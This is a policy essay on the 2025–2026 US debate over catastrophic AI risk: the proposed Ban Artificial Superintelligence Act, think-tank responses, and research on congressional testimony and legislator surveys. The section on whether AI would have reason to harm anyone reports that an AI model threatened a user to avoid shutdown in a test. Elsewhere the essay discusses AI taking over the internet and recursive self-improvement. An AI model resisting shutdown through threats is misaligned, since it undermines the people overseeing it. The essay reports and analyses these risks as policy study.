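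The critics were mainly worried about lawmakers and donors, whom these experiments didn't cover, but the evidence on those groups mostly counts against the critics too. President Biden's 2023 order dealt with civil rights as well as weapons, and California enacted a law on companion chatbots within weeks of SB 53. Catastrophic risk remains a small part of the AI work that the Ford and MacArthur foundations support. Colorado did weaken its law on algorithmic discrimination, but business objections to the cost are a likelier cause than talk of extinction. Nobody can know how much more legislators would have done about bias if they had never heard of runaway AI.

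The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss. Several of the AI industry's leading executives and investors fund Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. This suggests that they aren't seeking strict rules that only incumbents can afford. But a company could still enjoy the prestige of building something dangerous while paying to avoid regulation.

Critics on the left have since put more weight on corporate power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff repeatedly argued in 2025 that stories of AI takeover divert attention from the concentration of economic and computing power. AI Now's own 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, made a similar argument. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, doubts the technology itself. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble,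 not the Apocalypse*, he complains that the politicians who worry about AI's effects on children or the electric grid "are critics, not skeptics", because they still assume that AI will remake the economy. He thinks a speculative bubble is the greater danger. He may be right about the bubble, but railways transformed the country in the 19th century even though investors in them lost fortunes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a more careful alternative in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming a separate species. That comparison is harder to sustain now that AI does much of the work of improving AI, which electricity never did for itself. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI,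 reports that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

### September 2026

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

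Five days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly from Anthropic and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026).

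Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies and governments to cooperate in slowing the improvement of AI models, which is far short of a permanent ban, and he wanted more outside observers in the laboratories. Otherwise, he warned, the world risked devastating cyber and biological attacks and a loss of control over AI, which might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and nearly 1,400 other employees of frontier companies supported the idea.

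President Trump replied on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", and called the risk a "HOAX". The next day Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. A week later Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That last claim is hard to reconcile with calling the risk a hoax, since a technology that could decide which country dominates the world could presumably also do great harm.

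The resignations and essays can't have inspired the ban, because Sanders and Casar announced it first. Its origins go back at least to March, when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call, by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that both came from the Future of Life Institute. The quotations are good evidence that this advocacy group's texts reached Sanders's staff. But Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, whereas the 2025 statement would lift the prohibition once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it.

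### What the bill would forbid

The sponsors narrowed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it on 23 September. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. If Brockman was right about Astra, the earlier definition might have covered a product already on sale. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the introduced text bans systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

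Officials could not safely wait to see whether a system met the second definition. The bill therefore also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers
- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
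- deceive people
- modify its own functions

Separately, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and the state laws. The smallest cluster that the order covered could in theory reach it in about 28 hours. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter, and would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

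| Measure | Which developers or models | What the government could stop | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Nothing before release | Fine of $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above set levels of revenue and AI spending | Models that present an imminent catastrophic risk, for a limited and renewable period | Fine of $10 million a day |
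| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Models above 10^25 operations; any system with a precursor trait | Any advanced model without approval; superintelligence and precursor systems permanently | 20 years in prison |

The precursor clause is the bill's most important provision and its worst drafted. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system showing even one of the traits. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that people already use.

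Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But a department could hardly charter a model that the same law forbids. If most capable general-purpose models can help with AI research or deceive someone, the temporary pause would be permanent for them. The criminal penalties, which Reason reports also cover reckless violations, make this more serious. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a company that knew similar models had shown a listed trait could reasonably fear prosecution for training a new one.

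Specifying a degree of danger in the law would fix much of this. The law could, for example, forbid models that give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, instead of any model that gives "uplift". Officials would still need tests to decide what counts as substantial.

### R Street on control of computing

Adam Thierer, who had proposed the moratorium on state AI laws, and Nicholas Thielman wrote the R Street Institute's reply, *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They objected to "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation" and warned of damage to competition, national security and free speech. They also pointed out that the pause was indefinite and that a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI between 2025 and 2032 was at stake.

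The last and most practical objection is that the pause would end when officials had staffed the department and written its rules, so much would depend on a president and Senate who might dislike the law. A hostile administration could leave posts empty and freeze the industry for years, or appoint people who wanted the pause over and would approve nearly everything. Thierer would presumably object to the first outcome and Sanders to the second.

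Thierer and Thielman also argued that Sanders's plans contradict each other. Earlier in 2026 Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies and that a national wealth fund share out the returns. The more Congress restricts AI, they said, the less money there will be to share. That is true, but someone can consistently want the public to profit from permitted AI while banning a kind that might kill everyone. Their suggestion that the real purpose is simply government control doesn't follow from the tension between the bills.

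The word "authoritarian" suits some parts of the bill better than others. Governments already forbid private citizens to keep smallpox or plutonium, and few libertarians object. Whether superintelligence should be forbidden too depends on how dangerous it is. Neither R Street's label nor the size of the investment can settle that, though the investment does make a wrong decision more harmful. R Street's fear is well founded when it comes to the ban on possessing a precursor system. That ban could apply to a university or hobbyist with a downloaded model that can deceive people, and officials could enforce it only by finding out what is on private computers.

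### A ban in one country

Supporters of an early ban on superintelligence argue that there may be no second chance. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports its researchers' view that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, it will cause an unprecedented catastrophe. Sanders added that if company leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced. Some of the companies' employees agreed with him. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, saying "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

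Such statements are serious evidence that informed people are frightened, but Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgement and nobody has measured the risk. If he is right, the benefit of a ban is how much stopping American companies lowers the chance of catastrophe. That chance may fall only slightly if companies in other countries reach the same point a year or two later, and the ban would then mostly change where the catastrophe starts. This objection is stronger than the usual one about losing a race, because it holds even for someone who accepts everything MIRI believes.

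Sanders and Casar partly answered it. Their bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. But the American pause would not depend on an agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory pause on those terms. He replied that companies in other industries did not regulate themselves according to their own tolerance for risk, which is a good argument for regulation but has little to do with China.

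Yusuf Mahmood's testimony is an unlikely source for a better reply. He said that China keeps up partly by copying and stealing American models. If so, a US halt would also slow China, because it would have fewer new models to copy. But it would not stop China, whose developers would have every reason to close the gap by themselves.

Several people who accept the danger therefore wanted an agreement with China first. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for inspections and safety standards that both countries would accept. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he did not endorse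 their bill and said "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Whether AI would have a reason to harm anyone

Two scholars at AEI questioned the danger itself. James Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, attributed the demand for a ban to the temperament of the people making it. He wrote that people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism, and that their calls to ban superintelligence were "inevitable". This may describe some of Sanders's supporters, but it does not fit Hubinger, Cerón Uribe and Scholz well, because they work for the companies causing the disruption. It also leaves open whether the fears behind the proposed ban are justified.

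In *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us*, Jim Harper (2026) argues that an AI "loosed on the world" would have "no reason or impulse to do us any harm". Other writers have defended this idea more fully. They argue, roughly, that people want to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Since AI is built by engineers and did not evolve by natural selection, they think that anyone who expects it to want power is mistaking it for an animal.

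The standard reply, from Bostrom, is that nearly any goal gives a system reasons to keep running and acquire resources. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by the Cato Institute project HumanProgress, calls this reply "too clever by half" and objects that the word "goal" is ambiguous. It argues that an animal's goals ultimately serve the survival of its genes, while nothing similar lies behind a machine's goals. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, sets out both sides of this dispute.

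Harper and his allies are right that nobody should assume an AI will be resentful or ambitious. But their conclusion depends on a much stronger claim, that a system without evolved drives won't do harmful things while pursuing its task. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, observes that AI agents able to carry out complex plans will act as if they had wants and fears, whether or not they have any. The Anthropic model that threatened a user to avoid being shut down did so in an artificial test. The test doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it shows that a machine with no evolutionary history can produce the behaviour that Harper rules out.

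The people who use an AI can also supply the motive for what it does. Franzen, who dismissed the risk of extinction, worried that people would use AI to oppress and kill others. A model can help a terrorist design a virus without any motive of its own, so the bill's clause on weapons would still have a purpose even if Harper were right about escaped AI.

Salib's main argument is awkward for both sides. He thinks an AI capable of improving itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself, and might therefore decline to build them. If he is right, self-improvement is less likely than many people assume, and he suggests that regulators should pay more attention to other dangers. But an AI may not get to choose whether to build its successor, because companies currently decide whether to give AI research to AI, and GovAI's figures suggest they are doing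 so quickly.

### Between a ban and a race

Brookings responded in September by asking scholars from across the institution about AI's risks and what regulation could prevent. *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026) collects their answers. An earlier Brookings article, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025), took a middle position. It said policymakers were right to spend most of their limited time on more urgent risks, and it welcomed the Paris AI summit's move away from existential ones. But it also said policymakers must understand the existential threat as AI approaches general intelligence. It quoted a remark, usually credited to Stephen Hawking, that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

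This ordering made sense when general intelligence seemed far away. But it gives officials no way to know when to change their priorities, and by September 2026 Brockman was suggesting that that point had perhaps arrived. An official who followed the article's reasoning would now have to spend much more time on loss of control than the article recommended in 2025.

Third Way had rejected slowing AI development before the bill existed. In mid-2025 its adviser Mike Sexton wrote a memo that described two fringes, "doomers" and accelerationists, and proposed a course between them. In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, he called regulation designed to slow AI "a fool's errand", because the technology would advance anyway and China would shape it. He opposed licences for developers and limits on open-source models, but also rejected the accelerationists' faith that technology automatically helps society.

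The memo is less dismissive of safety than its tone suggests. Sexton warned that hostile states and terrorists might use AI to cause catastrophic harm, and that "rogue AI itself poses security challenges". He wanted the FBI, NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency to coordinate against rogue AI, and the government to work with companies to guard their models from spies and check that the models do what people intend. His plan differs from the safety movement's mainly in that it relies on defending against a dangerous system after it exists. That may work against hackers with ordinary tools, but it would work much less well against a system that can outthink its defenders, which is the possibility that concerns Sanders.

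Events also weakened Sexton's main assumption, reasonable in 2025, that no one could slow AI progress. After September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that companies should slow it, so the remaining obstacle was getting rivals and other countries to agree. The part of his argument about China is as strong as before.

RAND tried to avoid choosing by proposing a "Freedom of Action" strategy in a long paper. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark summarised it in September in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). Since nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will go, the paper recommends spending money now to keep America's options open. Its proposals include a clearer view of who has large amounts of computing power, technology to verify international agreements, and "break-glass" plans for emergencies. The strategy aims both to preserve American advantage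 and to "ensure humanity's survival with agency". The second aim is striking because a RAND spokesperson had played down existential threats a year earlier.

RAND's plan answers part of the objection to a ban in one country. A treaty is worth little if neither side can check what the other is training, and someone has to build the means of checking before the talks begin. But if a country waits to decide and superintelligence arrives before the verification technology does, it will have lost the option of a verifiable treaty and, by default, chosen to race.

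### Allies and opponents on the same side

The proposed ban divided the right at least as much as the left. Luke Nicastro argued in *The American Conservative* that a political response was becoming urgent, mainly because people inside Anthropic had confirmed Coxon's fears. He wrote scathingly that the White House justified rejecting restraint by the need to beat China, and blamed any doubts on effective altruism, which it treated as a hidden enemy. Bannon shared a stage with Sanders for similar reasons.

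Other conservatives sided with Trump. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* mocked Coxon as a "random guy" who had appeared out of nowhere to ask for regulation at home and abroad. It is fair to ask who helped Coxon get so much attention, but the answer would not affect the estimates given by Hubinger and Amodei, who were both well known in the field and had something to lose by speaking.

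AEI is divided in a less obvious way. Harper and Pethokoukis see no good reason for a ban, while AEI's Council on AI Ethics has endorsed a way of reasoning about human dignity that could support one. Harper's argument doesn't address the council's worry, because an AI with no wish to harm anyone could still make human life emptier.

On the left, Sanders and AI Now agree that a few companies have too much power but disagree about whether superintelligence is a real prospect. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". AI Now thinks talk of such machines distracts from the companies' power, while Sanders considers the machines the best argument for acting against the companies. His bill is some evidence against the distraction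 argument, because fear of extinction led here to the harshest proposal yet for limiting the companies' power.

Third Way is closer to R Street than to Sanders on licensing, but it is closer to Sanders than to Harper on whether rogue AI is worth planning for. The safety movement was also divided. Some laboratory employees endorsed the bill, Amodei asked for a slower pace, and Steinhauser praised the sponsors' purpose but wanted something more measured.

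### Casar's narrower ban

Cappelletti noted that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. After the November elections, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" on the *Machine Gods* podcast to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought it could be a priority for the next Congress and might even attract Republicans. The day before Casar first used social media to call for such a ban, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

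A narrower ban would avoid many of the earlier bill's problems. It would not criminalize people whose models can deceive someone. It would apply mainly to a few companies and target the process most likely to leave officials too little time to react. But when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and, as Reason observed, never defines it. Engineers at every leading laboratory already use AI to write code and run experiments. A workable law would have to specify how much of this is allowed, perhaps by limiting the share of research that AI may do without close human supervision. By the measure GovAI cites, that share was already about a quarter at Anthropic in August.

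## What publication counts, testimony and surveys of legislators show

RAND's part in President Biden's order, the veto of SB 1047 and the proposed ban on superintelligence all made news because they were unusual. Researchers have also counted thousands of policy papers, witnesses and citations, and surveyed state legislators about AI. Most of these data end before any bill on catastrophic risk reached a governor, so they are more useful for describing how think tanks normally work than for determining who influenced a particular law.

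### Policy papers before ChatGPT

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes a yearly collection of statistics called the AI Index. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts the AI policy papers that 42 organisations published in 2019 and 2020. (Its appendix gives the number of organisations as 36 but names 42.) Twenty-seven of the organisations were think tanks, policy institutes and university centres, including Brookings, Heritage, Cato, RAND, CSET and AI Now. The others were civil society groups, companies and consultancies. A "policy paper" could be a long report or a blog post, provided it dealt with a specific issue and made clear recommendations.

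The Index sorted the papers into 17 topics. Innovation and technology, international affairs and security, and industry and regulation were the most common main subjects. Ethics, bias and privacy were usually secondary subjects.

This count has no topic for catastrophic risk, so it can't show how many papers concerned it. "Human control" is only a keyword under privacy, safety and security, alongside consumer protection and European privacy law, so a paper about a model escaping its developers would have been counted with papers about data protection. The Index's topics covered most of the debate at the time, so the missing category suggests that few think tanks were writing about catastrophe. But the Index also left out ITIF, which had been arguing about superintelligence since 2015, as well as R Street, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Including them would have added papers on both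 sides of that argument.

Besides think tanks, Congress got written advice on AI from its own Congressional Research Service, which published 243 reports that discussed or mentioned AI during the 2019–2020 Congress. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) counted US policy papers again, but it too appeared before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which the subject changed a great deal.

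### Who testifies in Congress

The largest study of congressional witnesses, *How Are Politicians Informed?* by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 people who appeared at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Think tanks and universities together supplied 8.45 percent of them, a share that rose gradually over the period. Federal officials made up 25 percent, corporations 8.9 percent and trade associations 6.5 percent. The study doesn't separate think tanks from universities, so the share for think tanks alone must be smaller.

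In the House, that share hardly depended on which party had the majority. Democratic majorities invited more people from labour unions and fewer from trade associations than Republican majorities, but about as many researchers. Divided government made more difference: when the president belonged to the other party, the researchers' share rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 9.3 percent, and the share of federal officials fell by 2.6 points. Ban and colleagues think committees are wary of officials who answer to a president of the other party, and look elsewhere for expertise.

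Committees also invite more researchers when they are exploring an issue than when they are considering a bill. For bills, they turn to unions and trade associations. This pattern is an average over thousands of hearings, so it is a weak guide to any single one. The Senate hearing of September 2023, where Jeff Alstott of RAND testified alongside witnesses from two other think tanks, fits it, but Ted Cruz's exploratory hearing of 2016, which had no think tank witnesses, does not.

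The researchers a committee hears can also change while their share stays steady. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations among about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021, including the work of 231 think tanks. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control, especially in the House. Together, the two studies suggest that a new majority listens to different experts without changing how many it hears.

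Think tanks mostly cite their own side as well. Left-leaning institutes cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and they became more insular over the period. Right-leaning institutes cited their own side more than twice as often as they cited the left. Both sides were less insular in papers that used scientific research because they cited institutes without a clear ideology, such as RAND, not because they cited each other more. Yusuf Mahmood's reliance on the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2026 is similar.

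Kim and colleagues stress that these are associations. Less divisive subjects may simply attract more science. They also note that citations don't capture private briefings or moves between jobs. Those were two of RAND's main channels of influence in 2023, so citation counts would probably understate its influence on Biden's order.

### Three AI hearings in 2025

Counting witnesses at a few AI hearings can easily give a misleading answer. Three well-known hearings in May and June 2025 had 11 witnesses in total.

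| Hearing | Companies and investors | Trade associations | Think tanks | Advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce Committee, 8 May | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | None | None | None |
| House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, 21 May | Marc Bhargava (General Catalyst) | Sean Heather (US Chamber of Commerce) | Adam Thierer (R Street), Amba Kak (AI Now) | None |
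| House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, 25 June | Jack Clark (Anthropic) | None | Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments) | Mark Beall (AI Policy Network) |

Witness lists rarely show which party invited whom. Republicans chaired all three committees, and the chair has the final say over most invitations, although the minority has a right under the rules to call some witnesses. Kak was almost certainly the Democrats' choice for the 21 May hearing, since she opposed the ban on state AI laws that the full committee's Republicans had just approved. Bhargava, Heather and Thierer were probably the Republicans' choices. There is no good basis for guessing who invited the witnesses on the other two lists.

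Think tanks supplied three of the 11 witnesses, or 27 percent, apparently far more than the historical share. Even if the 11 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval (by Wilson's formula, which suits small samples) would run from about 10 to 57 percent. The share rises to three in seven, or 43 percent, if the Senate hearing is left out, and falls to one in seven, or 14 percent, if the hearing of 21 May is left out instead.

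The sample isn't random, either. None of the 11 witnesses was a federal official. If a quarter of all witnesses are officials, a random draw of 11 would include none only about 4 percent of the time (0.75^11 ≈ 0.04). Well-known hearings tend to be the ones with famous executives.

How groups and witnesses are classified can also change the result. If Beall's group counted as a think tank, the share would be 36 percent. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* lists Helen Toner, who appeared at an earlier Senate AI hearing, as an academic formerly in the technology industry, though many people would call her employer, CSET, a think tank.

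These hearings show that a Republican committee heard both R Street and AI Now on the same day, and that a Senate committee discussed the AI race with four company executives and nobody else. The sample is too small to establish a trend or to show that one party likes think tanks more than the other. An invitation to testify also doesn't show that anyone listened to the testimony.

### Party-aligned think tanks and polarisation

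The political scientist E. J. Fagan has argued that some think tanks helped to divide the Congress they serve. *Elite Polarization and Partisan Think Tanks* (Fagan 2022) used data on testimony, newspaper citations and revenue from 1973 to 2016. Fagan's later book, *The Thinkers*, concentrates on four institutes with close ties to a party: Heritage and AEI on the right, and the Center for American Progress and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities on the left. In an interview with Grossmann (2024), *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, Fagan said that how often they testified in one Congress closely tracked polarisation in the next.

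Fagan considers the fit too good to take literally, because it would mean that nothing else had polarised Congress. Ideological donors, interest groups and the changing geography of the parties all increased the demand for partisan experts, and think tanks met it. Think-tank scholars also make up a small share of witnesses, which makes a simple causal story unlikely. An early version of Fagan's data, described in Salem Center's *Ideologues and Technocrats*, contained 1,100 appearances by think-tank scholars, compared with hundreds of thousands of witnesses in Ban's study. The gap is large even allowing for the different periods and institutes.

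The two bodies of research seem to disagree about what happened to testimony after 1995, when a new Republican majority cut Congress's own analysts and abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on new technology. In LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*, Fagan reports an "explosion" of testimony from six party-aligned institutes after the cuts. But Ban and colleagues found that the two House committees that had relied most on the office invited at least 24 percent fewer witnesses from think tanks and universities than comparison with other committees would predict.

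Both findings can be right, because Fagan counts a few partisan institutes across Congress, whereas Ban's category includes every university scientist. The new majority may have wanted think-tank economists to discuss welfare reform, while the science committee may have heard from fewer scientists because it had lost the staff who knew which ones to call. The science committee's loss may matter more for AI, because the abolished office would have been an obvious source of neutral advice.

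Fagan also found that party-aligned institutes paid most attention to the most polarised issues, except for foreign policy. They paid little attention to science and technology, on which there was little party conflict. That describes AI policy in 2016 quite well. Heritage and others did not necessarily make AI contentious by taking it up, because institutes also take up issues that are already contentious.

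### A survey of 129 state legislators

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how an issue that starts out nonpartisan becomes partisan. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent, and none was in California.

Of those who did answer, about 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. The parties differed more on questions about government power. Among Democrats, 67 percent chose formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and 51 percent thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

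The party differences found in this survey are more reliable than the agreements, because it included only roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, and opinion near an even split, a gap between the parties must be about 18 points to be statistically significant (1.96 × √(0.25/43 + 0.25/84) ≈ 0.18). The parties could therefore differ by about ten points even where the survey found "no significant difference".

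The survey also reveals little about think tanks, because it combined "academic researchers and think tanks" into one option when legislators ranked whom policymakers should listen to. On ethical questions, both parties ranked that option second of seven on average. Legislators who trust academics might still ignore some think tanks, as a Republican might ignore AI Now or a Democrat might ignore Heritage. The survey included no questions about catastrophic risk.

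### Four ways an AI bill becomes partisan

Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with four case studies covering five laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identified four things that can set off a partisan fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which established policy field the bill falls into.

Their best example of the first is Idaho's 2019 law on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters initially presented it as a bill against racial bias, and some legislators denied that there was any bias to fix. The sponsor, a Republican, then dropped a requirement to show that the software was unbiased and kept one that opened it to public inspection. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.

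In Illinois, some Republicans' support depended on the type of requirement. A 2019 law, which both parties supported, required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a bill required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it required only reporting and had no enforcement provisions.

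Two Colorado laws on AI drew different witnesses. At hearings on insurers' use of AI in 2021, ten insurance associations and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified on opposite sides. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The next year six academics, more than any other type of witness, supported limits on facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for the bill. The second bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming only a dispute about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of choice "subsystem shopping", in which a bill's supporters attach a new issue to whichever existing policy field gives it the best chance.

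Four cases are too few to separate these causes, since the Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and opponents. The study also covers only bills that passed, so it may miss the partisan fights that killed others. Still, its ideas help explain some later events. Idaho's bill had support from a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened. Marsha Blackburn's defence of Tennessee's musicians in 2025 was similar. In both cases, an industry that AI might disrupt gave a Republican a reason to support regulation. The scheme is less useful for Utah's HB 286, which died after the White House objected, because no president was pressing state legislators on AI votes in 2019.

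The paper also warns that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may see disclosure as a first step toward further regulation, while Republicans may hope it will prevent any more. Supporters of SB 53 gave equally varied reasons for backing it, so we should be careful about calling its main ideas settled.

### Why people disagree about AI risk

Party is only one source of disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyse arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

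Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed on what AI could currently do and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Arguments about AI companions depended much more on values and definitions, such as whether comfort from a machine counts as real human connection.

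That matches much of the dispute between think tanks. ITIF and Bostrom's readers both wanted AI to benefit people, but they expected very different kinds of AI. The work of AEI's Council on AI Ethics fits the second kind of argument, because better forecasts would not settle what makes a human life meaningful. Podcast guests are not legislators, though, and Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave, which may differ from the reasons they held.

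If the main disagreement is about forecasts, evidence ought to reduce it, and Dean Ball's change of mind about frontier regulation is an encouraging example. But Fagan's work suggests that an institute with a firm position can supply a forecast to match, and that members of Congress who already agree have little reason to look for a better one. When Congress considered climate bills in the late 2000s, Heritage estimated their cost by assuming that wind and solar power would be no cheaper in 2020 than in 2010. By Fagan's recollection, this overstated the price of wind and solar about eightfold.

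### When a law matches a paper

The more likely a law was to resemble a think tank's paper anyway, the less the resemblance shows that the paper influenced it. Advocates and critics of think tanks often treat such a resemblance as proof of influence.

An unusual detail shared by an institute and a bill is much stronger evidence of influence than a common proposal, as some invented figures roughly illustrate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an institute influenced a bill, and then finds that both call for incident reporting. If the bill would have included incident reporting 95 percent of the time with the institute's influence and 80 percent of the time without it, the estimate should rise only to about 34 percent. If they instead share an odd definition that would appear 40 percent of the time with the institute's influence and 2 percent of the time without it, the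 estimate should rise to about 90 percent.

An institute that makes many recommendations will also see some become law by chance. If each recommendation had a 10 percent chance of becoming law whatever the institute did, and the chances were independent, an institute that made 20 would have an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one adopted (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). It would mention the adopted ones in its annual report and leave out the rest. A fair test would list every recommendation before looking at the law, as the comparison of Alstott's six recommendations with Biden's order did.

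Officials can also influence think tanks. Analysts hear what officials are drafting and write in support of it, as Alstott may have done. Fagan regards nearly everyone in Washington as an "agenda taker", who takes up subjects already under discussion and rarely introduces new ones. Of the four institutes in *The Thinkers*, only Heritage changed its topics noticeably to follow Congress. A Heritage paper that appears just before a vote may therefore be a response to the bill.

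Even when a law does grow out of an institute's proposal, it may not be a success for the institute. In the late 1980s Heritage developed a plan to require everyone to buy health insurance, with subsidies for those who couldn't afford it. Republicans offered it as an alternative to the Clinton administration's reforms, Mitt Romney used it in Massachusetts, and it became the framework of President Obama's Affordable Care Act. By then others, including scholars at the Center for American Progress, had reworked the plan, and Heritage opposed the law.
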